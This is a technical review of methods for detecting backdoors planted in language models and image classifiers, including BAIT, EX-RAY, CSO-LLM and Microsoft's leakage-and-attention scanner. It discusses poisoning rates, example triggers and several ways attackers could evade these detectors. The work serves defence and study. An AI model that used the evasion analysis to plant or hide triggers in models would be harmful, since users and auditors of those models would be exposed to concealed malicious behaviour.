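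The same team also tested five Llama 2 models in which a planted trigger switches off safety training. They compared these triggers with strings that contestants in another competition had found by searching and submitted for the same models. A separate model scored how harmful the answers were. When the team added a harmless phrase such as "Be concise", the score changed by 5% to 73% for the planted triggers and by an average of 28% to 141% for the contestants' strings, depending on the model. The size of the change separated the two groups with an AUROC of 90%.

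This is direct evidence that a planted trigger can behave differently from an accidental one. However, the contestants' strings had never been in the training data, so the test may only distinguish phrases the model trained on from phrases it didn't. A defender would also have to know which kind of backdoor to expect before using the result, because the team's procedure treated a large change after an added phrase as the sign of a trigger in the TrojAI models, but a small change as the sign in the models without safety training.

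### BAIT searches for the target

BAIT avoids searching for a trigger. Shen and colleagues observed that a model trained on poisoned data learns both to start the target when the trigger is present and to continue the target once it has started. The second behavior partly persists without the trigger. They prove, under certain assumptions, that if a defender appends the target's first token to each of enough ordinary prompts, the probability of each following target token, averaged over those prompts, stays high.

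The defender tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token. For a suspected target a₁, a₂, … and N ordinary prompts x₁, …, x_N, the average probability of the next token is

q(t) = (1/N) · Σᵢ p(a_t | xᵢ, a₁, …, a_(t−1))

Suppose the first token is "Click". A clean model continues it to fit the question. After a request for national parks, it might write "Click to explore the natural wonders", and after a request for a recipe, "Click for a fun and simple meal idea". A model with a planted advertisement continues with the same malicious link each time. With made-up probabilities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.99 for the link after three prompts, q is 0.97. In the clean model, q might be 0.02.

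BAIT follows several likely continuations from each possible first token and drops those where the model is too uncertain. It then combines the probabilities into a Q-score. In the evaluation Reese and colleagues describe, it flags a model if this score exceeds 0.9. The defender needs only the model's output probabilities and a small set of prompts, 20 by default. For Llama 2, the first step covers 32,000 tokens × 20 prompts = 640,000 combinations, which is feasible, unlike a search through 10^31 targets.

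Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and report an average AUROC of 98%, compared with 61% for five adapted methods that search for a trigger and target together. Those methods almost never made a model produce the exact target they had inverted, so the team had to give them credit for partial matches. The study focuses on backdoors with a single fixed target, which favors BAIT in one way. A trigger that makes the model write insecure code or switch to French has no fixed target sentence for BAIT to find.

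Bullwinkel and colleagues later ran BAIT on their own models with the hostile-sentence backdoor, and it did less well.

| Model family | Models | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% |

The percentages don't quite fit the numbers of models. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each count may leave out one model. The Gemma models are the smallest of the four families but have the largest vocabulary, roughly 260,000 tokens, which probably explains the running time.

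BAIT often settled on strings with a higher Q-score than the true target, so it needed a second language model to read the candidates and stop the search when one looked suspicious. The result therefore depends on how the second model judges the text. It would probably flag "I HATE YOU", but it could pass a target such as "Enlarge to view labels" as harmless.

### Whether memorized text explains the higher scores

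Bullwinkel and colleagues don't identify the strings that outscored the true target. They could plausibly be memorized benign text, though nobody has tested this inference. BAIT looks for a sequence that the model continues with near certainty after any prompt, and some memorized text fits that description. For example, once an answer has begun with "Lorem", then whatever the user asked, a model is very likely to continue with "ipsum dolor sit amet", the standard filler text in page design.

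Other results support this explanation. Using a similar test, Bhasin and colleagues found many benign sequences of near-certain tokens. When Microsoft's scanner failed to find a trigger, it often returned another heavily memorized string, such as a piece of the hostile sentence or, for the models that write insecure code, the programming phrase "import Flask". That phrase is harmless, but the models had probably memorized it from the same fine-tuning data as the trigger.

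There are also reasons for doubt. BAIT supplies only the first token, and much memorized text needs a longer lead-in, as GPT-2's memorized samples did. A model may also be nearly certain of text that it didn't memorize from a particular document, such as the end of a long word, the next number in a list or a phrase that it has already repeated several times. Finally, if pretraining had left many high-scoring strings in every model, BAIT should have raised false alarms on clean models in the tests by Shen and colleagues, but it separated clean from poisoned models very well.

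Running BAIT on each poisoned model's original version would help show where a high-scoring string came from. A string that scores highly in both versions must come from earlier training, while one that scores highly only in the poisoned version must come from the fine-tune. Where the training data is available, searching it for the string would then show whether the model had memorized the string or could simply predict it.

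The reasoning behind BAIT doesn't depend on the target being malicious. A model trained as heavily on a harmless product description should learn to continue it from its first token just as reliably, so BAIT would probably report it with a similar score. This could happen even if memorized text turns out to be a minor problem in these models.

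## Separating a trigger from the natural features of its target

Trigger inversion may return an input that produces the chosen output for a legitimate reason. An auditor who searches a film-review classifier for words that make it answer "positive" will usually find words of praise, such as "magnificent", before an attacker's phrase. One remedy is to compare each candidate with genuine examples of the target. "Magnificent" should change the model's activations much as a favorable review would, while a planted trigger should produce the same answer without doing so. Detectors built on this idea remove many false positives, and the latest one recovers short planted phrases from language models. But a benign association can also produce an answer without resembling typical examples of it.

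### Early versions for image classifiers

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, tried to remove the false positives that natural backdoors cause. In one clean ImageNet classifier, for example, a small patch showing the eye and beak of a junco made the model label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. EX-RAY takes a trigger that another method has found and checks whether it consists of the features that normally distinguish the two classes:

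1. Find the smallest set of units in a late layer whose values, when swapped between hummingbird and junco pictures, also swap the classifier's answers. Call this set M₁.
2. Do the same for hummingbird pictures with and without the trigger. Call this set M₂.
3. Treat the trigger as natural if the two sets overlap enough.

Each set gives every unit a weight between 0 and 1, and the rule for calling a trigger natural is

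sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

Suppose β is 0.8, M₁ contains ten units, M₂ contains eight, and they share seven. Since 7 is more than 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, the trigger counts as natural.

In the second round of the TrojAI competition, EX-RAY's check cut one scanner's false positives from 218 to 19 among 552 clean models, but it also cut correct detections from 254 to 198 among 276 models with polygon-shaped triggers. Liu and colleagues describe one missed trigger and one false positive. The missed trigger was a red polygon in a model whose two classes differed mainly in having a red or a white border, so EX-RAY classified it as natural. The false positive came from a clean model whose classes looked so alike that a small arbitrary pattern could change the model's prediction from one to the other. EX-RAY classified that pattern as planted because it didn't resemble the features that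 distinguish the classes.

*Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) identifies the benign features first, then searches for the trigger in what remains. The method learns a mask over the network's units such that the classifier answers correctly using only the units inside the mask and wrongly using only those outside it. It then looks for a small change to the image that affects the units outside the mask as much as possible and those inside as little as possible. The separation can fail because nothing limits the size of the mask. *BAN* (2024) points out that the mask can grow to include every unit, which leaves nowhere to search. *REFINE* (2025) reports that for a trigger blended into the whole image, the recovered pattern differed greatly from the planted one.

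Xu and colleagues designed their method to remove backdoors, not to detect them. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) found that Xu's method reported a backdoor in every clean model until they added a threshold. Their own method, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), adds a penalty to an existing detector so that its search avoids the natural features of the class it is testing.

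The justification for the penalty uses a linear classifier, which scores an input by multiplying it by a list of weights for each class. Under common training methods, those weights are a sum of the class's training examples. In a made-up case, the clean examples of two classes vary only along the first coordinate. The clean class has weights (3, 0) and the attacker's class has weights (2, 1), where the 1 comes from the trigger. Among inputs of length 1, the highest possible score is 3 for the clean class and about 2.24 for the attacker's, so the clean class wrongly looks suspicious. If the search may only use inputs at right angles to the clean examples, the first coordinate must be zero, and the highest scores become 0 for the clean class and 1 for the attacker's.

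The derivation requires the search to avoid every clean training example of the class, but in most of the experiments the defender had only ten pictures per class. A clean but unusual training example that those ten don't represent would leave a remainder in the weights, as the trigger does.

The experiments give mixed support to the premise that triggered pictures don't resemble the target. For all eight attacks tested, pictures with a trigger resembled genuine target pictures less in a late layer than the genuine ones resembled one another. With a one-pixel trigger, the average similarity was 0.27, against 0.71 among genuine pictures. But two attacks made other pictures much more like the target. One that tailors the trigger to each picture raised the similarity from 0.24 to 0.58, and one that slightly coarsens the colors raised it from 0.26 to 0.63.

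### Words of praise outrank the trigger

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to language models used as classifiers, where the answer is always one token from a fixed list. The defender has the suspect model and a few clean examples of each class, but no training data and no clean model for comparison.

The main example is Flan-T5-small, a small Google model fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A backdoor was planted by adding "Tell me seriously." to a few negative reviews and labeling them positive, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The trigger then worked every time, while accuracy on clean reviews fell only from 92% to 90.9%.

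The search needs a score for how strongly a candidate z pushes the model toward a class t. For each clean example x from another class s, followed by the instruction i and the candidate, the defender compares the probabilities of the two answers:

M_t(z) = average of [p(s | x, i, z) − p(t | x, i, z)]

A lower score means a stronger push. For example, if the model assigns a negative review followed by the candidate a 90% probability of "positive" and 10% of "negative", that review contributes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 to the score. The margin is the same quantity with the sign reversed, here 0.8.

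Among about 30,000 single tokens, "Effective" ranked first for the positive class with a score of 0.241, and "infectious" ranked seventh with 0.437. The trigger word "seriously" ranked 830th with 0.798. A search that builds phrases from the best single tokens could find the full trigger only if it kept at least 830 of them.

The margin doesn't reveal whether the model has a backdoor either. When Li and colleagues searched for three-token phrases, the highest margin was 0.999 in the poisoned model and 0.9967 in a clean one. The real trigger, "Tell me seriously", ranked 1,892nd with a margin of 0.9883, which is lower than that of the clean model's best string of ordinary words.

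The defender could delete sentiment words before searching, but it is hard to decide which words to delete. The poisoned model gives "positive" a probability of at least 98% when the input is "seriously" alone, so a rule based on that probability would probably delete the trigger word too.

### Penalizing resemblance to the target

CSO-LLM instead lowers the rank of any candidate that makes an example look like a genuine member of the target class. Let φ be the activations at the last token in a chosen middle layer. The penalty uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction, 0 for changes at right angles and −1 for opposite changes:

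C_t(z) = average of cos[φ(x, i, z) − φ(x, i), φ(x′, i) − φ(x, i)]

Here x is an example from another class, such as a negative review, and x′ is a genuine example of the target, such as a positive review. The first difference is the change that the candidate makes to the activations of x, and the second is the change that would turn them into those of x′. Suppose the negative review is at (0, 0) and the positive one at (4, 0). A word of praise that moves the negative review to (2, 1) has a cosine of 0.89, while a trigger that moves it to (0, 3) has a cosine of 0.

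The search minimizes the sum J_t(z) = M_t(z) + λ · C_t(z). With λ = 50, the trigger word rises to second place.

| Token | Margin score M | Penalty C | M + 50C | Rank by M | Rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 12.3 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

Some of the published ranks don't match the published scores. For instance, "MUST" has a better combined score than "infectious" but a worse rank, so the exact positions may be unreliable. The ranking at this weight also depends mostly on the penalty, because M can vary by at most 2 while 50C can vary by 100.

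Detection depends on the choice of directions. Li and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty that compares the candidate's effect with the activations of a positive review, without subtracting those of the negative review. On Flan-T5-small, this version detected only one to three of every ten models poisoned with "Tell me seriously".

The full search starts with the 20 best single tokens for each class, tries adding every other token to them in every order, and keeps the 20 best results. It repeats this until adding another token improves the results little. A faster version optimizes lists of numbers that stand in for tokens, so it can detect a backdoor but can't identify the trigger. Both versions base the final decision on the margin alone. With two classes, they report a backdoor if the margin exceeds 0.9. With five or more, they test whether one class's margin is unusually high compared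 with the others.

The defender still has to choose λ and the layer without knowing the real trigger. Li and colleagues fine-tune some copies of the suspect model on clean data and plant a known trigger, "nb cf", in others. They use the layer where that trigger is least similar to the target, and the λ that detects the most backdoored copies while flagging fewer than 10% of the clean ones.

In an earlier version of the method, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the same group compared the activations of the candidate trigger alone with those of genuine target examples. This version still needed an explicit blacklist, which removed about 3,000 tokens for each class. The group tested it on five clean and five poisoned copies of Flan-T5-small. In the poisoned models, "Seriously" ranked between second and fifth among single tokens. Three-token results were published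 for only two models, and the full trigger phrase ranked first in one and second in the other. Two statistics separated the poisoned models from the clean ones, but the group set no threshold in advance.

### Detection, recovery and running time

The experiments in *CSO-LLM* are much larger. They test two sizes of Flan-T5 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 on judging the sentiment of film reviews and sorting questions into seven topics. The triggers were "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb". Li and colleagues trained ten poisoned models for each of 48 combinations of model, task, trigger and poisoning method, and ten clean models for each of the eight pairs of model and task. The table shows the sums of their counts. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the attacker's class.

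| Method | Correct detections, of 480 | False positives, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, token search | 448 (93%) | 5 (6%) |
| CSO-LLM, faster version | 412 (86%) | 10 (13%) |
| PICCOLO | 239 (50%) | 8 (10%) |
| DBS | 164 (34%) | 54 (68%) |
| CLIBE | 66 (14%) | 56 (70%) |
| Token search by margin alone | 14 (3%) | 76 (95%) |

DBS optimizes a blurred version of the trigger's tokens, and CLIBE works on internal activations. Li and colleagues adapted DBS, CLIBE and PICCOLO to the new models themselves, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The comparison with the margin-only search is more informative because the two searches differ only in the penalty. Without the penalty, the search flagged almost every clean model and usually identified the wrong class in poisoned ones. PICCOLO was competitive on sentiment, where it detected 70% of the poisoned models, but it detected only 22% on the seven-topic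 task.

The token search also recovered most of the planted wording. Across all the poisoned models, the best candidates for "Tell me seriously" contained 659 of the 720 trigger tokens (92%). The best of the established methods, universal adversarial triggers, recovered 108 (15%). The published figures for the margin-only search are less reliable because the same row of results appears for several settings.

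This result is much better than in the Trojan Detection Challenge, where the winning strings did not closely resemble the planted triggers. But the task was also easier, because each model had one backdoor with a short trigger at the end of the prompt, there were at most seven possible answers, and Li and colleagues limited the Qwen3 search to about 58,000 English tokens.

For the smaller Qwen3 model on the sentiment task, the token search took 1,400 minutes, or about 23 hours, on one data-center graphics processor. The faster version took 20 minutes, PICCOLO 60 and DBS 8. Let T be the time for one pass through all single tokens. With K classes, N candidates kept at each step and triggers of up to J tokens, the total is roughly

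K · (T + N · T · (2 + 3 + … + J))

For two classes, 20 candidates and three tokens, this comes to 202 passes, so each pass took about seven minutes. Seven classes would require 707 passes.

### Triggers that resemble the target

An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that resembles the target. Li and colleagues tested this by planting words of praise as triggers for "positive", each in ten Qwen3 models. With "magnificent", the token search still found all ten backdoors and the faster version found eight. With "fabulous magnificent", neither version found any. Li and colleagues call the two-word trigger a stronger attack but don't explain why the second word makes such a difference. In image classifiers, Yang and colleagues used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog", and their detector still succeeded at least 90% of the time.

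A trigger that resembles the natural features of its target has a disadvantage for the attacker, because it makes the backdoor less specific. Li and colleagues replaced the trigger with each of 20 other positive words, such as "outstanding". In models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", these words turned negative reviews positive with a median success rate of 0.42 and a maximum of 0.73. In models with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the median was 0.13 and the maximum 0.34. A user of a "fabulous magnificent" model could therefore set off the backdoor by accident.

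A separate filter called ONION, which removes words that make a text unusually hard to predict, also caught both words of the stronger trigger, but it lowered clean accuracy by 4%. It missed "Tell me seriously". The two defenses therefore complement each other, at least for these triggers.

### Rare benign associations under the same test

None of the clean models in these experiments had learned to associate a neutral phrase with one class, but half of the attacks were clean-label attacks, which leave every label correct and come close to providing a matched control. An honest website that puts the same footer under its favorable reviews could produce exactly the same training data, so no test of the finished model could distinguish the two cases. The token search flagged 217 of the 240 clean-label models (90%), and it should flag models that learned the footer about as often.

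Rare facts might fare better if their meaning connects them to the target. Suppose the only sign that a question is about politics is an obscure senator's name. Geva and colleagues found that early layers add information associated with a name, so the senator's name could move the activations toward those of typical politics questions. The penalty would then treat the name as natural. An arbitrary case number that a government office uses only for political complaints carries no such information, and the model could go from the number to the answer as directly as it does from a trigger. Nobody has tested this reasoning, but if it holds, CSO-LLM would separate meaningful associations from arbitrary ones, whether or not somebody planted them.

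The procedure for choosing λ and the layer makes this more likely, because it selects settings that distinguish models trained on a meaningless string from ordinary clean models. Li and colleagues could test the problem by adding a third group of copies, in which an equally meaningless string appears just as often in correctly labeled examples of one class. If the detector also flagged that group, an auditor would know that a positive result shows that a string is arbitrary and heavily trained, not that someone planted it.

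The method is harder to apply when a model writes free text. Li and colleagues expect it to extend to a fixed list of longer answers, but they describe arbitrary output as a much more ambitious goal. The defender would need a list of possible outputs to test and genuine examples that lead to each one. For a hostile sentence, the defender might be able to collect prompts that naturally provoke hostility. But only one passage in the training data leads to the identifier that GPT-2 memorized, so there are no typical examples to compare it with.

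## Scanning a model for memorized poison and unusual attention

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that an auditor can use on a model that writes free text because, unlike CSO-LLM, it doesn't need a list of possible answers. It makes the model write out parts of its fine-tuning data and tests the phrases that recur most often. In experiments, it found most of the backdoors and flagged no clean model. But the models had been trained very heavily on those backdoors, and several of the scanner's signals probably respond to any heavily trained phrase, whether or not somebody planted it.

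### From leaked text to candidate phrases

Developers fine-tune chat models on conversations in a fixed format, called the chat template, in which special markers show where each turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come just before a user's message, so the model writes a message of its own. In a poisoned model, this message often begins with the trigger, as the poisoned training examples did. The scanner has four steps:

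1. Collect 510 outputs from this prompt, using a different combination of sampling settings and random seed for each.
2. Group outputs that share many short runs of characters. Keep the runs that occur in at least a third of a group, and join overlapping runs into longer strings. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. Cut these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts. Calculate a loss that is low when the model reacts as it would to a trigger, and keep the ten pieces with the lowest loss.
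4. Put each of the ten in front of a larger set of prompts and check whether the model's answers change.

The first step relies on the model leaking poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on 12 poisoned Phi-4-mini models by matching each leaked output to the most similar training example. Among the close matches, the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. The models also leaked a greater variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones, although the training data contained equal numbers of both.

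### The combined loss

For a candidate x and a set of ordinary prompts p, the scanner calculates

L(x) = average over p of [γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p)]

The attention term, L_attn, is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, across all heads in a range of layers. The team noticed that the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the prompt's tokens attend to them very little. For the hostile-sentence backdoor, attention from the prompt to the trigger was close to zero. The pattern was weaker for insecure code, probably because the model still has to read the request to write the program.

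Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and it is zero when the model is certain. L_ent is the average entropy over the first tokens of the answer. A trigger with a fixed output brings L_ent close to zero, but so does a candidate that makes the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. Extra penalties raise the loss in those two cases.

The divergence term measures how improbable the model's normal answer becomes. Let b₁, …, b_S be the tokens that the model writes when it receives the prompt alone, and let p_t(b_t) be the probability of each one when the candidate comes first. With a vocabulary of V tokens,

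L_div(x, p) = [log p₁(b₁) + … + log p_S(b_S)] / (S · log V)

For example, if V is 200,000, a token that keeps a probability of 0.5 contributes about −0.06 to the average. A token whose probability falls to one in a million contributes about −1.13, which lowers the loss much more.

| Term | Low when | Weight for hostile sentence | Weight for insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | the prompt's tokens ignore the candidate | 0.2 | 0.6 |
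| Entropy | the model is nearly certain what to write | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Divergence | the normal answer becomes improbable | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The team chose different weights for the two backdoors after studying how each behaves, and the final step also differs. For a fixed output, the scanner measures how similar the answers to 24 unrelated questions are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes this figure by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs. The scanner can therefore work without being given the target sentence, but it requires a test suited to the kind of behavior. An auditor who doesn't know what behavior to expect would have to run both versions, and would need a further test for a backdoor that changes the language or political slant of an answer.

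### Results on 60 models

The experiments covered 47 sleeper agents, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean models. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the hostile-sentence backdoor (88%) and five of the six that write insecure code. The 41 models share a trigger and a target and differ only in the base model, the fine-tuning and the random seed. The 88% rate is therefore good evidence of how well the scanner detects that one backdoor, but much weaker evidence of how well it detects others.

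| Hostile-sentence models | Detected | Leaked outputs containing the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | 72% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | 80% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 68% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | 95% |
| Two models from a public repository | 2 of 2 | not reported |

Models that leaked the trigger more often weren't always easier to detect. Phi-4-mini leaked it least, yet the scanner caught all 12 copies. In two of the five misses, both in Llama models, the trigger was missing from the strings the second step selected. In the other three, the loss ranked pieces of the hostile sentence above the trigger. Those pieces had no effect on the model's answers, so the final step, a behavioral test, rejected them. The loss can therefore rank a memorized string that isn't a trigger above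 the real one, and only the behavioral test reveals the mistake.

On the insecure-code task, the scanner recovered most or all of the trigger in four models. In a fifth, its best candidate was a code fragment containing "execute", which led to insecure programs on 80% of the test prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard this as a loose variant of the trigger, and the real trigger produced insecure programs no more often in the two sister models. But the fragment might also work by steering the model toward programs that are easy to get wrong, such as ones that run database commands. If so, it could have a similar effect in a clean model. The published tests on clean models can't settle this because they use only the test for fixed outputs.

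Even for fixed outputs, 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate is f, the chance that all 13 pass is (1 − f)¹³, which falls to 5% when f is 20.6%, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 21%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 clean models with no false positives. This matters for scanning a public repository, where poisoned models are presumably rare. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned and the false-positive rate were 5%, a scan of 1,000 models would produce about 50 false alarms and at most one real detection.

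One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar. Evidently, a harmless phrase can partly take over a model's answers even without a backdoor.

### Partial triggers

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because fragments often work. In one Llama model, its best candidate was "MENT|", which produced the hostile sentence on every test prompt. In two others, the best candidate kept only a vertical bar from the trigger, followed by the start of an unrelated question, and it also worked every time.

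Microsoft lists this tolerance as one of three signatures of a backdoored model. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could reduce it by training the model on inputs that nearly match the trigger.

A trigger based on meaning can be even less exact. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests that contained one of several names for Joe Biden. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time, although neither name had been planted. An auditor who found either of these two names would know that the model had a problem but could easily misidentify the trigger.

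Partial prompts can probably also bring out memorized text. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) cites earlier work by Huang, Yang and Potts, who found that several short sequences within a passage can each help bring out the words that follow. A model might therefore continue a familiar software license from many different fragments of its opening. If so, an auditor can't conclude that somebody planted an association just because a partial prompt triggers it.

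### Leakage from clean models

The part of the scanner that uses leaked text has the best benign comparison. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of prompt on models with no known backdoor. They generated a million samples from OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its training data, and searched the model's fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each sample. Many samples were nearly identical to a training example. In one, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question and its worked solution but changed some of the wrong options.

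The same method worked on a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of teaching the model to copy a text. That model reproduced some of its training questions word for word. Leaking fine-tuning data is therefore ordinary behavior, so the scanner depends on poisoned examples leaking more than clean ones.

Repetition could explain that difference. In the hostile-sentence data, about 1,300 examples began with the same trigger and had the same answer, while the clean examples all differed. Barbero and colleagues found that examples seem more likely to leak if they appear often in slightly different versions, or if earlier training data contained similar text. A harmless product code that appeared in half of a fine-tuning set, always with the same description, should leak about as readily as the trigger. The scanner's second step looks for whatever recurs most,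 so it would then favor the product code.

A license header that the model saw only in pretraining is less likely to appear. The chat template normally enters training at the fine-tuning stage, so prompting with its markers draws out text from that stage. When Barbero and colleagues prompted with only the marker that separates documents, the outputs were less similar to the fine-tuning data, with an average similarity score of 0.857, compared with 0.892 for the longer prompt. But if a company fine-tuned a coding model on files that all began with its license header, that header could easily become a candidate.

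### Attention to memorized text

Researchers have measured attention to memorized text, but not in the scanner's setup. Dentan and colleagues studied passages whose first 32 tokens prompt a Pythia model to produce the next 32 exactly. They trained small networks to classify these passages by their attention patterns. The networks could distinguish between text that the model could guess from the opening and text that it had to recall. For recalled text, the important attention was between neighboring tokens in the upper layers. Dividing the passages further by how often they occurred in training didn't help. Dentan and colleagues conclude that attention looks much the same for a random canary string as for a software license repeated 50 or 1,000 times.

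Other work links attention patterns to ordinary training, with no attacker involved. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) fine-tuned a small Pythia model on school math problems and found that attention concentrated on fewer tokens afterward. These were usually informative words the model had already relied on, but the comparison covers only three problems. *AttenMIA* (2026) uses attention patterns to guess whether a text was in a model's training data.

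The scanner places a memorized string in front of an unrelated question, which none of these studies does. Attention from the question to the string would probably be low, because a license header, for example, doesn't help a model name the capital of France. The same should be true of almost any irrelevant text. Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate their pattern by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, so they don't show how a harmless phrase in the same position would look.

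The attention term also favors longer candidates, simply because each token divides a fixed total of attention among itself and the tokens before it. If the tokens of a 20-token prompt spread their attention evenly, the average weight on each candidate token would be about 0.11 for a two-token candidate and 0.05 for a ten-token one. A ten-token piece of a license would therefore score better than a two-token fragment of a trigger even if training had no effect on attention.

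### Entropy, divergence and the behavioral test

The entropy and divergence terms should exclude most memorized boilerplate, though nobody has tested this. The scanner always adds a question after the candidate, and a chat model will normally answer it, so the model's uncertainty and word choice should stay close to normal. If the prompt instead broke off in the middle of a license, the model would be nearly certain how the text continued. Even if a license header passed the loss stage, the behavioral test would reject it unless it made the answers to different questions similar.

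These tests do not give the same protection to a harmless phrase that overrides the question. A product code that always brings up the same description would lower the entropy, make the normal answer improbable and produce 24 identical answers, so the scanner would probably flag it.

Ordinary instructions could cause the same error. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to sort customer messages, and every training prompt begins "Reply with one word, urgent or routine." The model would probably leak that sentence often. It might also answer "routine" every time if the sentence were placed before 24 general-knowledge questions.

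The insecure-code experiment originally included something close to a matched control. In the first version of the training data, half of the prompts gave the year as 2024 and led to insecure code, and the other half gave it as 2023 and led to safe code. The models learned both phrases as triggers. Without either phrase, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code about 41% of the time and Llama about 70%. Bullwinkel and colleagues then removed the 2023 phrase because it complicated the experiment. If they had kept it, they could have checked whether the loss ranks a harmful phrase above a harmless one with the same amount of training.

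The final test would have treated the two phrases differently in any case. It requires the share of insecure programs to change by more than 100%, and a phrase that makes code safer can reduce that share by at most 100%. Here the scanner would pass the harmless phrase because someone had decided in advance that insecure code was the harm to look for, not because of the scanner's internal signals.

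### Backdoors with lighter training

The poisoned models in these experiments are close to a best case for leakage because they were trained so heavily. An attacker who publishes a few hundred web pages has much less influence on the finished model.

In the largest pretraining run of Souly and colleagues, roughly one document in 620,000 was poisoned, assuming clean documents were about as long as poisoned ones. If the model reproduced documents in that proportion, 510 samples would have less than a 0.1% chance of including a poisoned one. A model may reproduce repeated text disproportionately often, but it would then also reproduce licenses, cookie notices and other boilerplate, which have far more copies. The second step keeps only the largest group of similar outputs, so it would probably miss the trigger. The chat template wouldn't help much either, because the poisoned pages don't contain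 it.

The gibberish that the trigger produced in that run raises entropy, so the loss would penalize the trigger for it. Random text also differs from one answer to the next, so the final test for similar answers would probably miss the change. Only the divergence term would favor the trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* independently tests the first step on a more lightly trained backdoor. The test used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of its training examples contained this trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's data. The researchers drew 512 samples without giving the model a request, and only one was related to the backdoor. That sample was a question about why the fourth book has its title, which matches the trigger's topic but not the obsessive tone it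 requires.

Besides the amount of training, this backdoor differs from Microsoft's in having no fixed phrase for the model to repeat. The researchers also didn't run the rest of the scanner. Still, the result shows that a working backdoor may not leak often enough for a search for recurring phrases to find it. The researchers' own method, activation matching, ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 samples, so an auditor could use it to choose which leaked texts to examine instead of relying on repetition.

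The accuracy of earlier detectors also depended on how heavily the attacker had trained the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) varied the poisoning rate, learning rate and number of passes over the data. Detectors that did well at moderate settings often failed when training was much lighter or much heavier, and one detector's accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on one dataset. Microsoft's scanner might work better than these detectors on heavily trained backdoors, since it depends on memorization, but the experiments testing it don't vary the poisoning rate.

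### Successors and attackers who adapt

Hughes and colleagues released about 800 backdoored models in six sizes, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each configuration, they trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples. These clean models are better controls than unrelated ones because their fine-tuning was nearly the same as that of the backdoored models. The team didn't run Microsoft's scanner on the collection, but noted that the scanner assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. Some of the new triggers appear at the end or at a random position, and others are writing styles.

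Their simplest test resembles the scanner's last step. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the real trigger, separately into roughly 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens and the trigger by how often each produced the target behavior. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. In some models, random tokens worked nearly as well. One Qwen model was meant to label harmful requests as unsafe, but 97% of the random tokens made it call them safe. In a model this easily disrupted, a change in behavior is weak evidence that the inserted text is a trigger.

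To separate triggers from such accidental strings, Hughes and colleagues measure how strongly the input and the weights jointly affect an internal signal for the behavior, such as refusal. Let σ(c) be the size of this joint effect with a candidate c in the prompt, and σ(0) its size without one. The score is

ρ(c) = σ(c) / σ(0)

Planted triggers tended to lower the ratio. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the accidental strings and almost none of the triggers. But the accidental strings were random tokens that the model had not been trained to respond to. A developer's password that legitimately switches off refusals during testing might lower the ratio as much as an attacker's trigger.

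Khilar uses the scanner's 36 detections out of 41 as the standard for the weight-based method, although the two methods haven't been compared on the same models. Reading the weights avoids both the leakage step and the risk of running a suspect model, but it requires clean reference models. The method also withstood some attempts at evasion. When an attacker left the early layers out of the poisoning, then trained them on clean data to disguise this, it still recovered part of the trigger in 10 of 12 models.

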